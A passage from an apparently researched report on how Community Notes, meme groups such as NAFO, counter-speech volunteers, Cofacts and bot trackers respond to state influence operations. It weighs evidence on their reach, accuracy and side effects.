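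The 13.55% figure leaves out misleading posts that no contributor noticed. It also counts some posts that were never misleading, because contributors sometimes propose notes on opponents' posts. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* gives the example of Joe Biden, whose posts attracted 1,011 proposed notes between January 2023 and June 2024, of which X published 13.

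How often misleading posts get a published note varies with the subject and with how hard the claim is to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) examined 2,250 posts about vaccines that contributors had flagged as misleading between January 2024 and June 2025. Only 6.9% had a published note. For the study, 382 Americans rated how believable the claims were and how hard they would be to check. Notes were published on 9.3% of the posts rated easiest to check and 5.0% of those rated hardest. The rate was 4.6% for claims that were both hard to check and believable.

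Contributors wrote just as many notes on difficult claims, but fewer people rated them. The best note on a post received nearly 25 fewer ratings for the hardest claims than for the easiest. The share of raters who rejected these notes did not rise in a way that would suggest a dispute, so Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoid the effort. They also considered whether raters rightly held back because the hard claims were true, but GPT models with web search did not find harder claims any more likely to be true.

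Only two people judged each post, and they often disagreed. Such disagreement tends to hide real patterns, so the difference the study found between easy and hard claims is more convincing. The researchers could include only posts that were still online in August 2025. Because authors delete noted posts more often than other posts, the true coverage was probably somewhat above 6.9%.

Politics attracts the most note-writing, roughly 30 to 45% of the monthly total according to Mohammadi and colleagues. But *Request a Note* (2025), which covers 98,685 posts on which users had asked for a note, found that political posts were less likely than others to get one. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) found that 10% of the viral hurricane falsehoods they sampled had a note. The notes took 46 hours on average to appear, and by then a post has usually received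 almost all its reposts.

A claim that is easy to check can also be hard to correct if it is politically useful. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, a rumor spread that one candidate had received no votes in an update of the count. Community Notes struggled to correct it, although DiResta points out in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that anyone could refute it from the county's public records and that a federal prosecutor called it false.

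### The 2024 riots in the UK

In the summer of 2024 an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. False claims about the killings spread online, and rioters attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. Demos, a British think tank, later published one of the few accounts of how Community Notes performed on X during a fast-moving crisis.

According to Full Fact's *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons*, users could see only 4.6% of the notes in Demos's dataset, about half the usual publication rate on X. The New World reports that notes took an average of 19 hours to appear on the riots' first day. A typical post has collected more than 80% of its reposts by that age. Posts with misinformation and an unpublished note drew at least 86 million views. The true total may be higher because Demos could count only posts that were still online nearly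 a year later.

Posts that explicitly threatened minorities drew another 92.7 million views. Notes could have done little about these posts, because a threat contains no factual claim to correct.

Demos concluded that Community Notes were "fundamentally unfit" for such a crisis. The data support only the narrower finding that few notes appeared and that they appeared late. They cannot show how much violence faster notes would have prevented, because there was no comparable riot in which notes worked well. Meta's Oversight Board has since advised against introducing notes during crises or protracted armed conflicts. *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, by the legal scholars Ayalew and O'Sullivan, endorses that advice.

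### Trust and accuracy

People trust notes more than bare warning labels, mainly because notes explain what is wrong. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* reports an experiment that compared notes with simple flags from expert fact-checkers. Replacing a flag with a note made Trump supporters 4.5 percentage points more likely to see a misleading post from their own side as misleading, and Biden supporters 2.4 points more likely. The change made no significant difference to how either group judged posts from the other side, perhaps because people already doubted those posts.

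Published notes are usually sound. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites research that judged notes on COVID-19 vaccine posts to be typically of good quality. There is less evidence on how notes affect posts without one. Readers who get used to seeing notes may assume that a post without one is accurate, which is called the implied truth effect. Slaughter and colleagues could not test for it. Because few misleading posts get notes, even a small effect could offset much of the benefit.

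### Posts from influence operations

None of these studies separates the posts of an identified influence operation from other misleading posts. Their averages include posts by sincere believers, jokers, advertisers and, presumably, some operators. There are reasons to expect notes to work differently on an operation's posts.

Accounts an operator controls will repost a message whether or not it carries a note. If these accounts supply half of a post's reposts and the note cuts real users' reposts by 46%, the total falls by only 23%, and the post still looks popular. Operators who can replace an account in minutes also have little reputation to protect, so they have less reason to delete a post that gets a note. Many posts from influence operations have almost no audience. Slaughter and colleagues found that posts with few reposts often gained slightly after a note, so correcting an obscure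 post may help it spread.

Notes have the strongest effect on people who have never interacted with the post's author, and a newly created front account has few loyal followers. An operation that depends on strangers to share a fake video may therefore lose more from a note than a politician with devoted fans would. X also automatically shows some notes on other posts with the same image or link, so one note may correct several posts when an operation reuses a clip across many accounts.

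Researchers could test these expectations with existing material. In 2026 Clemson's Media Forensics Hub published reports on Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations, including a network linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards that was active on X. X's public data record which posts received proposed notes and when each note appeared. Researchers could match the reports to these data to find what share of a known operation's posts received proposed notes and how long the notes took to appear. Measuring the effect on spread would be harder, because they would need repost histories from before X suspended the accounts.

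## Memes, mockery and organized replies

Some volunteers reply to propaganda in groups, with jokes, memes and rebuttals, because replies, unlike crowdsourced notes, appear at once and need no approval. The best-known group, the pro-Ukrainian network NAFO, has recruited supporters in many countries, raised money for Ukraine and won praise from several governments, but there is no good evidence on whether it reduces the reach of Russian propaganda. The best quantitative evidence on organized replies comes from Germany and concerns hate speech more than false claims. In experiments, humorous corrections work about as well as serious ones, and short replies from other users have small effects.

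### How a meme campaign is meant to work

NAFO grew out of a fundraiser in May 2022, when the digital artist Kamil Dyszewski, who posts as @Kama_Kamilia, offered custom cartoon dogs to people who donated to a volunteer unit fighting in Ukraine. Supporters, who call themselves fellas, still earn a personal dog avatar by donating to a Ukrainian cause or buying from a shop that donates its profits. Members recognize each other by their avatars, and a weekly "See a Fella – Follow a Fella" drive encourages them to follow one another, which gives their posts a larger audience.

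*‘Unleash the hounds!’* (Johais and Meis, 2024) describes how members respond when one of them spots a Russian official or sympathizer repeating the Kremlin's position. They flood the replies with messages that support Ukraine or mock the post, a tactic they call "bonking". They sometimes add the hashtag #Article5, after NATO's collective defense clause. They often try to "ratio" the post, or give it far more replies than likes, so that anyone who opens it sees how many people reject it.

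Members prefer ridicule to rebuttal partly because they think Russian propaganda does not deserve a serious answer. Munk and colleagues add that a joke can reach people who would never compare competing accounts of an event. Officials also look foolish when they argue with a cartoon, and one founding member said that "the moment somebody's replying to a cartoon dog online, they've lost".

The best-known example is from June 2022, when Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organizations in Vienna, defended the invasion on Twitter by claiming that Ukraine had shelled civilians in the Donbas since 2014. A NAFO member replied that by this logic Russia had to bomb all of Ukraine's civilians because some civilians had come under fire in an internal war. Ulyanov answered, "You pronounced this nonsense. Not me." Members turned his stilted answer into a stock reply to pro-Russian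 accounts, and it soon appeared on mugs and T-shirts sold to raise money for Ukraine.

The exchange embarrassed Ulyanov, entertained NAFO's supporters and helped with fundraising. It is unknown whether it made anyone less likely to see or believe his claim about the Donbas. The exchange also depended on Ulyanov's reply, which an automated account or a more disciplined official would not have written.

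### What NAFO has and has not shown

Participation in NAFO is well documented, but its exact size is unknown because it keeps no membership list. *(Con)Trolling the Russian Information Warfare Efforts* (Ceuca, 2026), a sympathetic study from a Romanian think tank, cites media estimates of tens of thousands of participants by late 2022. Munk and colleagues surveyed 255 members and supporters in 2024. Of these, 183 had circulated memes, 177 had donated money to Ukraine, 159 had reported hostile accounts to platforms and 87 had made memes themselves. Reporting hostile accounts attracts less attention than the jokes, but it could do more to reduce those accounts' reach if platforms remove them.

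NAFO has also raised money, but the total is uncertain. Ceuca cites press estimates that its fundraising and merchandise had brought in over $1 million by mid-2022, and notes that a group without leaders has no central accounts to check. Munk and colleagues point out that United24, one of the fundraising organizations NAFO supports, has raised over $1 billion. Most of that may have come from donors with no connection to NAFO.

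Official praise is the easiest part of NAFO's record to verify. The group held its first summit in Vilnius on July 8, 2023, three days before NATO's summit there. Lithuania's foreign minister, Gabrielius Landsbergis, presented it with the Star of Lithuanian Diplomacy, and Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, sent a video message. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has also honored the group. These politicians already supported Ukraine, so their praise shows that NAFO is useful to its allies, not that it has persuaded anyone else.

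There is some evidence that the memes raise morale, mainly among members. When asked how the memes made them feel, 223 of the 255 respondents chose solidarity and 222 chose hope. Munk and colleagues also interviewed 18 of the respondents at length, along with 21 Ukrainian civilians. One civilian said that memes making fun of Putin gave a feeling of support after an attack on their region. But 11 of the 21 had never heard of NAFO, and another said they often had to search online to understand why a meme was funny.

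The study's evidence on persuasion is limited to what participants believe. About 75% of the NAFO members agreed that memes can have politically significant effects. People who think memes are useless are unlikely to join a meme group, so that figure is weak evidence that the members are right. Neither group of interviewees included the people Russia's English-language propaganda is meant to persuade, such as undecided voters in NATO countries.

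Johais and Meis argue that NAFO's storytelling can help Ukraine win the information war. They traced the group through tweets, videos, charity sites and news reports, which show what members did and how officials responded, but not how NAFO affected the audiences of Russian accounts. Munk and colleagues recommend that researchers and governments explore tools for tracing how memes spread and when they change opinions.

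A convincing test would be harder to run than the studies of notes, because no publication threshold determines which posts NAFO attacks. Members choose posts that annoy them or are already spreading. Researchers could compare attacked posts with unattacked posts by the same officials that had spread equally fast up to the time the attack began.

### Reconquista Internet against Reconquista Germanica

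German researchers and their colleagues abroad studied a group of volunteers over a longer period. Reconquista Germanica was a far-right group that tried to help the anti-immigration party Alternative für Deutschland in Germany's 2017 election. At its peak it may have had about 5,000 active members, who received daily orders on the chat service Discord and usually ran several accounts each. Its instructions recommended insulting young women fresh out of university and described a target's family as often a weak point. The hidden orders and multiple accounts fit the definition of an influence operation.

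Journalists exposed the group in 2018. Shortly afterwards, in late April, the television host Jan Böhmermann used his satirical show to encourage people to join an opposing group, Reconquista Internet. By about May 10, its Discord server had 62,000 registered users. Members shared links to tweets that needed a response, and others replied. They followed general principles rather than orders. These principles included respect for human dignity and a preference for conversation over "war". Although Reconquista Internet had started as a joke, its tone was very different from NAFO's.

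To see what changed, researchers analyzed 131,366 Twitter conversations from January 2015 to December 2018. The conversations began with posts by 22 prominent accounts of news organizations, journalists and politicians where one or both groups were active. The researchers trained software on about nine million tweets from the two groups' known accounts, then used it to label each tweet in the conversations as similar to Reconquista Germanica's speech ("hate"), similar to Reconquista Internet's ("counter-speech") or neutral. The software's scores agreed closely with the judgments of human raters.

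The shares of hate and counter-speech were roughly stable before May 2018 and then shifted until about September. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which volunteers simply added 11 tweets of their own to every 100 and nobody else changed anything:

| Share of tweets | Before May 2018 | From about September 2018 | If volunteers only added tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | About 30% | About 25% | 27% |
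| Counter-speech | About 13% | 21–22% | 22% |

The volunteers' own tweets could therefore account for the whole rise in counter-speech and more than half of the fall in the share of hate, even if no hateful tweets disappeared. That would still matter to readers, who would see more opposition in the replies, but it would not mean that the far right had posted less or reached fewer people.

Other changes are harder to explain this way. Counter-speech tweets began to attract more likes and longer discussions. The day-to-day relationship between hate and counter-speech also changed. Between the founding of the two groups, when opponents of the far right still acted alone, days with more counter-speech tended to precede days with more hate and less counter-speech. The researchers suggest that organized hate speakers were targeting individuals, who then gave up. After Reconquista Internet formed,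 days with more counter-speech tended to precede days with less hate and more counter-speech. This fits research on bullying, where bystanders are more likely to step in when they expect others to support them.

The researchers make no causal claim, because the whole country was arguing about the same issues at the same time and there was no comparable debate without volunteers. Large far-right rallies, including those in Chemnitz, took place in the summer of 2018, followed by a large counter-rally in Berlin. For several months that summer, almost every kind of tweet tended to be followed by more hate. Reconquista Germanica was also exposed just before its opponents organized, so members who feared discovery might have posted less even if nobody had replied to them.

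Within a few months, only 4,000 to 5,000 of the 62,000 registered volunteers were still active, and by the end of July the group had split into smaller ones. Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2023), in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, used different software on nearly the same conversations and found only a brief dip in hate after Reconquista Internet formed. Hate then rose again but was still below its previous level when the data ended.

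Lasser and colleagues also examined which kinds of replies preceded less hate in the recipient's next tweet, the rest of the conversation and the following days. Simple opinions without insults, whether or not facts supported them, were associated with the least hate. Sarcasm was associated with less hate over the course of a conversation, especially when Reconquista Germanica was active, but in some conversations it was initially associated with more. Constructive comments, such as facts or exposed contradictions, were associated with less toxic language in the following days, but also with more extreme speech.

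In the German study, angry tweets and tweets that mentioned the writer's own group or an opposing group usually preceded more hate. NAFO's humor relies on names such as "vatniks" and "orcs" for the other side, so these results count against its name-calling, though they give some support to its sarcasm. But the results come from arguments about immigration in one country, and the researchers say that their findings do not extend to misinformation. People can become more polite in a conversation and still believe a false story.

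### Experiments on humor and correction

Experiments can measure beliefs directly. In *Fighting lies with facts or humor* (2022), Boukes and Hameleers showed 849 Americans news articles, most of which falsely reported that crime was rising in the Miami area. One version also blamed undocumented Latino immigrants. Participants then read a plain fact-check, a satirical one in the style of the humor site The Onion, or an unrelated article about hurricanes.

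Both fact-checks reduced belief in the false article. On a seven-point scale, participants who read no correction rated its accuracy at 3.29 on average, compared with 2.20 after the plain fact-check and 2.35 after the satirical one. The difference between the two formats was not statistically significant. The plain fact-check worked best on people who already leaned towards its conclusion, while the satirical one worked regardless of prior leanings, which offers some hope that jokes can get past political loyalties.

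Readers of the satirical version reported a larger gap between their feelings towards their own party's supporters and the other party's than people who read no correction. The difference was 0.92 points on a scale from −9 to +9 and was barely statistically significant. The satirical article was the plain fact-check with two funny quotations and a new source label, so it contained the same statistics. The experiment shows that humor does little harm to a factual correction, but not that a joke without facts, which is what many memes are, would correct anything.

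*Laughing through the myths* (Droog, Burgers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with video. The study recruited 678 Dutch-speaking women aged 18 to 35, some of whom watched TikTok videos containing false claims about contraception. Satirical and serious corrections both reduced false beliefs and favorable attitudes towards natural contraception. Neither consistently made women more willing to accept true claims or improved their view of hormonal contraception. Corrections may weaken a false story without building trust in the accurate one, which is a problem if an operation mainly aims to make people distrust everything.

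The results for memes are more mixed. In *Designing effective disinformation corrections*, Huang and Yoon ran two experiments on corrective posts that attacked the source of a false claim, alone or with a factual refutation. One experiment concerned the oil industry's promotion of plastic recycling, which few people know the industry is behind. Memes that combined the attack with a refutation caused less mental discomfort than memes with the attack alone, and people who liked the message better were more willing to change their behavior. The same content without a meme did not have this effect.

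In the other experiment, on e-cigarettes, people already knew that manufacturers were behind the claims. The meme format helped whether or not the post included a refutation. Huang and Yoon advise caution with memes that introduce new or surprising information, because they can increase discomfort if the correction is incomplete. An exposed influence operation is usually news to the audience, so their results suggest that a meme about it should also explain what was false. They report effects on attitudes and intentions, which are weaker evidence than a change in what people share.

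The experiment closest to ordinary replies found the smallest effects. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the UK nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw no comments. A second group saw short comments from other users correcting four of the false posts, and a third saw the same comments with links to fact-checks by news organizations.

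| Country | Cut in average belief | Cut in average willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 1.2% to 8.2% | 1.8% to 8.4% |
| Brazil | 5.7% to 6.9% | 7.4% to 11.2% |
| India | 5.0% to 10.8% | 5.7% to 11.6% |

In the main analysis, only the two largest Indian figures, both for comments with a link, were statistically significant. Overall, adding a link made no significant difference. The comments also did not make participants more skeptical of false posts that nobody had corrected, so correcting one claim is unlikely to protect readers against the next. The effects in the UK were tiny, perhaps because few participants there believed the false posts to begin with.

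Altay and colleagues think corrections built into a platform, such as Community Notes, may have a larger effect than comments. That fits the finding that a published note cuts later reposts by roughly half, although their experiment measured stated willingness to share, which is not directly comparable with actual reposts. They also tested only a single comment. Twenty replies might be more persuasive than one because they suggest many people disagree, or readers might dismiss them as a mob. None of these experiments tested a flood of replies or used posts from an identified influence operation.

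In a 2021 field experiment on Twitter, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found that after another account corrected users for sharing false political news, those users retweeted lower-quality sources. Volunteers who reply to a sincere believer may therefore help bystanders but lead the believer to share worse sources.

### Whether replies help the posts they attack

Platforms tend to show people more of the posts that draw reactions, including mocking replies. NAFO's replies could therefore bring new viewers to the propaganda the group wants to discredit. News stories about the Ulyanov exchange, for instance, had to repeat his claim about the Donbas to explain the joke.

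A rough calculation suggests that a small increase in exposure would cancel the benefit. The largest cut in belief that Altay and colleagues measured was 10.8%. Even if every viewer read a correction that effective, 12% more viewers would bring total belief back to where it started, since 1.12 × 0.892 is almost 1. If only half the viewers read the replies, about 6% more viewers would be enough. This assumes that the new viewers are as easy to persuade as the original ones.

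NAFO's defenders can answer that its main targets are already famous. A Russian ambassador, for example, has his own followers and press coverage, so replies may bring few additional people to his statement, and those people would see the mockery along with the claim. Ridicule might also make an official's later statements less credible, although nobody has measured this. This defense is plausible for diplomats and state media but much weaker for obscure accounts.

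Volunteers can reduce the risk of amplifying a post by checking whether it has an audience before they respond. They can also report a fake account without replying to it, or joke about a screenshot instead of replying to the original post. But a group without leaders can only recommend these habits, and members looking for entertainment may prefer more provocative targets.

### Sincere people among the targets

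The second objection is that mockery hits people who sincerely hold the views being mocked. "Vatnik", a word for a cheap padded jacket, became a cartoon of Russians who believe the Kremlin's propaganda. The insult describes a belief, so it can apply to a paid operator or a sincere supporter. Outsiders often cannot tell the two apart either. One NAFO member told Munk and colleagues that friends repeated Russian talking points without knowing it. Another said that the people they argued with were "political enemies" even apart from Ukraine.

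Someone who opposes sending weapons to Ukraine for pacifist or budgetary reasons might face the same wave of replies as a Russian official. If that person stopped posting as a result, the volunteers would have narrowed a legitimate debate, which influence operations also try to do. Johais and Meis write that NAFO's output ranges from harmless jokes to posts that demonize and dehumanize the enemy. One post they quote calls the enemies "ontologically evil" and says that no act against them is wrong.

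Supporters reply that mocking an ambassador is a normal part of politics, and that a joke can be gentler than a lecture. The satirical fact-check gives this some support, since it worked on people regardless of their prior views, but it mocked a fictional politician, not the reader. Members also enforce some limits, though these vary from person to person. One told Munk and colleagues about banning people from a Reddit forum for joking about the rape of Russian women, while others share graphic images of war that some fellow members consider tasteless.

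The case for mockery is therefore strongest in a narrow situation, when a prominent official who already has an audience makes a claim that volunteers can show to be absurd. With an anonymous account, a volunteer risks insulting a real person or drawing attention to a fake one, so a polite reply with an explanation is safer. The German data also support calm disagreement, although they concern hate rather than false beliefs.

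NAFO's openness also puts its reputation at risk. Anyone can adopt a cartoon dog and use the group's hashtag, and *‘Unleash the hounds!’* cites a member who said the group sees infiltration by pro-Russian trolls as a real danger. A few fake fellas who threatened ordinary critics could discredit the genuine ones, and AI personas would make such impostors cheaper to run. The Russian state broadcaster RT has already called NAFO a bot army, and a group with no membership list has difficulty proving otherwise.

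## Volunteer debunkers and bot trackers

Some volunteers stay out of public arguments and instead check rumors that people send them, or trace networks of fake accounts and pass the evidence to journalists, researchers and platforms. The output of these groups is well documented, and one detailed study compares a Taiwanese group with professional fact-checkers. No one has measured whether any of these groups reduces an influence operation's reach. Case reports suggest that exposed operations usually change their methods and carry on.

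### How Cofacts answers a rumor

Many rumors never appear in public, so nobody can attach a note or a reply to them. In Taiwan they often circulate in private chats on Line, a messaging app with around 17 million users there, according to Nieman Lab. Cofacts, which volunteers from the civic technology community g0v ("gov-zero") launched in 2016, gets these messages to people who can check them:

1. A user who receives a dubious message forwards it to Cofacts' chatbot on Line.
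2. The chatbot searches a public database and returns any answers that volunteers have already written.
3. If there are none, the user can add the message to the database and explain why it needs checking. Other people who receive the same message can add their own requests.
4. A volunteer writes a reply and labels the message as a rumor, as fact, as opinion or as outside Cofacts' scope. The first two labels call for a source, and the opinion label calls for links to other views.
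5. The chatbot sends the reply to the user, and readers mark it as useful or not.

Cofacts sends out a reply once a volunteer has written it, without a publication test like X's note score. This saves the hours it takes to collect ratings for a note on X, but the quality of a reply depends on whoever wrote it. A user may receive several replies that disagree, and Cofacts warns that replies may contain factual errors. Volunteers can attach one reply to many similar messages, which helps when a rumor circulates in slightly different versions.

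### Cofacts and professional fact-checkers

By July 2021 Cofacts had collected more than 60,000 requests and 55,000 replies. *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds* (Zhao and Naaman, 2023) compared them with 2,631 articles from two professional sites, MyGoPen and the Taiwan FactCheck Center. Software paired a request with an article if their wording was similar and they appeared within 45 days of each other. In a test on 200 pairs, the software rarely made a false match but missed about a quarter of the real ones.

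In 879 pairs, no professional article existed when the request arrived. Volunteers answered first in 754 of these (86%). If same-day answers count as ties, volunteers were ahead in 618 cases, tied in 196 and behind in 65. Professionals were ahead in 22% of the cases that neither side answered within 24 hours, and in 4% of the rest.

This test favors the volunteers because it measures time from when someone asks Cofacts, and professionals may not have known about the rumor by then. In another 897 pairs, professionals had already published a check, and volunteers answered 454 of those requests by linking to one of the two sites. The median answer took 17 minutes when a professional check already existed and about 12 hours longer when professionals never covered the rumor. Some of the volunteers' speed therefore comes from professional work, much as notes on X often rely on fact-checkers.

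To compare accuracy, Zhao and Naaman excluded cases where volunteers could have copied a professional answer. In the remaining 321 cases with a clear verdict from both sides, volunteers and professionals agreed 98.8% of the time. But professionals had rated 309 of those claims false, so someone who called every claim false would have agreed with them 96.3% of the time. Two of the four disagreements were due to labeling or timing. Seven graduate students who did not know who had written each article found the volunteers' articles slightly clearer and the professionals' slightly more persuasive and objective.

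The two groups covered a similar mix of topics, although professionals wrote relatively more about medicine and COVID-19, and volunteers more about scams and party politics. Volunteers confirmed true messages more often. They labeled 22.2% of their replies as confirming correct information, while *Fact-check?* (2026) found that professionals had rated only 8.0% of 118,112 claims true. The figures come from different countries, but the gap makes sense because Cofacts answers what people ask, while professionals mostly choose their own claims. Wisconsin Watch, a professional outlet that answers readers' questions, rated 73.7% of them true. Confirming accurate messages may also build some trust in true claims, which corrections do not.

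Cofacts depends on very few people. Although 1,823 users had answered at least one request by 2021, a single account wrote about 48% of all replies and eight others wrote another 33%. Those nine accounts also answered faster. About 40% of their replies took more than a day, compared with 61% of everyone else's.

Cofacts' effect on how far rumors spread is unknown. Line chats are private, so outsiders cannot see how often people forward a rumor or whether someone who asks Cofacts passes on the answer. Cofacts records how many people look up each message every day, so researchers could test whether lookups fall faster after a reply appears, although lookups are only a rough measure of forwarding. Cofacts also doesn't establish who started a rumor, so it can weaken one of an operation's stories without exposing the operation.

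### How volunteers spot coordination

Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous group that tracks Russian influence operations on X, exposes the accounts that spread false stories rather than debunking each story. In The Record's 2024 interview *Antibot4Navalny*, one of the group's leaders argues that nobody can be effective by taking on false stories one at a time. This leader was the only member working full time. Other enthusiasts contributed regularly, and dozens of followers gave specialized help when needed.

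The volunteers start with a few accounts that look inauthentic. They find out what those accounts have in common, then gather and publish evidence that they are fake. After that, they follow new accounts that join the network. In October 2023, for example, the group found bots spreading a polished Russian-language video about the war in Ukraine. Soon the same bots were promoting fake articles to audiences in France, Germany, Israel and the United States. The articles came from Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that began in 2022 and imitates Western news sites.

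Most signs of coordination also have innocent explanations. The examples below come from Antibot4Navalny; The Insider, an independent Russian outlet that described a bot network in American domestic politics; and Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign*, which covers Bluesky, a smaller rival of X.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Account names | Doppelgänger's American bots had names starting with D, its French ones with J and its German ones with R | Chance, if there are few accounts |
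| Creation dates | About 80% of the accounts in the American network dated from September and October 2024 | A news event that attracts new users |
| Timing | A quarter of that network's posts appeared at a rate of over 200 words a minute, always at least 10 seconds apart | Pasted text or scheduling tools |
| Reused content | The same fake videos appeared on X and then on Bluesky | Supporters sharing what they like |
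| Account history | Dormant Bluesky accounts suddenly posted propaganda | An owner who has returned, or whose account someone hacked |

The "elves", who named themselves in opposition to internet trolls, do more of their work by reading. Fewer than 20 people started the movement in Lithuania in 2014. By 2021 it had about 4,000 unpaid volunteers in 13 countries, according to *The Role of Cyber "Elves" Against Russian Information Operations* (Klečková, 2022). They follow the public profiles of prominent Kremlin sympathizers and join closed Facebook groups under cover. The Czech elves, who organized in 2018, also collect chain emails, which spread propaganda among older people and which outsiders can't see. Their database holds thousands of these emails and grows by hundreds a month.

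A collection like this makes reused text easy to find. CEPA's *Elf Army* describes an email that claimed preparations for a jihad were under way in North Bohemia and recycled a 2016 article from the website Aeronet. Finding out who wrote the emails is much harder. Bob Kartous, the Czech elves' spokesman, said in Radio Prague International's *Czech Elves’ Bob Kartous* that journalists had tried and failed to identify who was behind them.

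### Real people mistaken for bots

A sign that rarely appears on real accounts can still lead volunteers to accuse many real people, because real people far outnumber bots. Suppose 100,000 accounts are discussing an election and 1,000 of them are bots. If 90% of bots and 2% of real people show a certain sign, volunteers relying on it would flag 900 bots and 1,980 real people, so more than two thirds of the accused would be innocent. If volunteers also required a second, equally accurate and unrelated sign, they would flag 810 bots and about 40 real people.

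Signs of coordination often appear together. NAFO's members have similar avatars, repeat the same slogans and reply in bursts, so a search for shared images, wording and timing would flag many of these volunteers. It is unclear how often volunteer trackers accuse real people of being bots. Publishing the evidence with each accusation at least lets others check it.

A volunteer who correctly identifies a post as Russian propaganda can still be wrong to call the account's owner a Russian bot, because the account may have been hijacked. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026) reports that Russian operators hijacked hundreds of Bluesky accounts in the spring of 2026. One belonged to Ben Gilbert, a professor in Colorado, and posted a fake news report blaming French support for Ukraine for police shortages in France. Gilbert learned of it from a reporter.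 Bluesky suspended the account of Pamela Wood, a political reporter in Baltimore, after it posted a similar fake.

False accusations can also help the operators. Antibot4Navalny's leader thinks the biggest achievement of paid trolls is that ordinary users now suspect each other and end conversations with people who disagree. Calling every opponent a bot makes this worse. Kartous says most people who spread disinformation in the Czech Republic are "useful idiots" or its victims, and that many honestly believe they are helping their friends.

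Some elves also sue public figures and the owners of disinformation sites, typically over hate speech, serious hoaxes or threats. According to Klečková, they care more about deterrence than winning, and never publicly say that the elves are behind the suits. That is legal, but it means a hidden group is trying to influence who speaks, which is uncomfortably close to what the elves oppose. Kartous (2022), in *Pro-Kremlin groups are deeply intertwined with Czech populist political parties*, recalls that about a dozen Czech academics criticized the group for years for "militarization" of the debate. Kartous thinks Russia's invasion of Ukraine proved the academics wrong.

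### Whom volunteers tell, and what follows

Antibot4Navalny takes its findings mainly to the press. Its leader spent 80% of a typical day promoting the work by compiling findings, pitching stories and writing posts. In just over six months, non-Russian outlets quoted the group in about 60 stories. The group had also collected more than 3,500 articles that Doppelgänger's bots had promoted.

The group's best-known discovery is Matryoshka, a Russian network that it exposed in early 2024. Matryoshka accounts post fake news reports and ask fact-checkers to verify them, which wastes the fact-checkers' time. Hundreds of other accounts repost the fakes. The group still reports on Matryoshka. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) used the group's information on 16 fake videos with CNN's logo.

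Other investigators build on the group's data. The news agency AFP used it to identify about 50 Matryoshka posts on Bluesky, in a report carried by Courthouse News. In *Operation Overload*, Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026) worked with Antibot4Navalny and a second volunteer group, dTeam, and found Matryoshka accounts on Bluesky posing as real political candidates and university staff. IFTAS's *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* describes a related collaboration on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, and lists signs that each server's moderators can use to identify the fake accounts.

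While Clemson researchers and dTeam were tracking the hijacked accounts, Bluesky took down up to a couple of thousand posts. It also reported that in 2026 it removed 4,907 accounts linked to state-backed influence activity, about double the previous year's pace. Bluesky runs its own detection, so it is unclear how many of these removals the volunteers caused. The increase could also mean that there were more fake accounts to find.

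The number of people who saw a post before its removal seems to have varied enormously. The Insider found that the most widely shared video in one set of Matryoshka videos on Bluesky had 288 reposts, while another had four. But millions of people saw the network's fabricated reports that the US Agency for International Development had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. Volunteers who expose a network may therefore spend most of their time on posts that almost nobody sees and miss the early hours of the one that spreads.

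The elves send regular reports to politicians, journalists and security services. During a 2020 dispute over Prague's removal of a statue of the Soviet marshal Ivan Konev, they compared Czech and Russian coverage, and Klečková reports that this helped journalists and state agencies follow the Russian campaign. The Baltic elves and Ukrainian partners campaigned publicly for Apple to stop showing Crimea as part of Russia in its maps app, but Apple continued to do so despite worldwide criticism.

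The elves' output is known, but not whether they reduced the reach of propaganda. Klečková writes that their memes reached hundreds of thousands of people, but that figure doesn't show how many people stopped seeing propaganda. Euronews' *Russian propaganda is 'overtaking' legitimate news in the Czech Republic* (2025) reports a study that found disinformation sites there publishing about 120 articles a day, a historic high, seven years after the Czech elves organized. Without the elves, the sites might have published as many articles or more, and the articles might have had more readers.

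### Whether exposed operations shrink

Exposing fake accounts makes it more expensive for an operator to maintain an audience. In a hypothetical network, each fake account costs $2 to set up and gets 100 views a day. If an account lasts 100 days, 1,000 views cost the operator $0.20. If volunteers get it removed after five days, 1,000 views cost $4.00, or 20 times as much.

An operator with a government budget can still afford that. Removal does more damage when it destroys something that took months to build, such as a fake think tank with real contacts. Public attribution can also drive away people who didn't know whom they were working for, like the local employees of the Dark Clark operation in Latin America.

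The best evidence that exposure shrinks an operation concerns Secondary Infektion, a Russian campaign that spread forged documents through fake accounts. *Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered* suggests that repeated exposure by platforms, journalists and researchers may have triggered steep drops in its output in July 2019 and January 2020. The evidence for this is only a match in timing, and the investigators were mostly professionals rather than volunteers. The analysis also links the operation to the leak of genuine UK trade documents and warns that such leaks can do far more damage than social media posts, so less output did not necessarily mean less harm.

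More often, operators have adapted. After Facebook and X blocked Doppelgänger's copy of the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, the operation posted links that looked meaningless and redirected readers to the fake site, as Correctiv's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) explains. This workaround requires thousands of web domains, so it raises costs a little, but it keeps the site available. Matryoshka switched from impostor accounts on Bluesky in early 2025 to hijacked accounts in 2026, perhaps because ordinary fakes had become easier to spot. Nearly three years after its exposure, it was still running campaigns. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) describes a fake *El País* video blaming Spain's housing crisis on sanctions against Russia and support for Ukraine.

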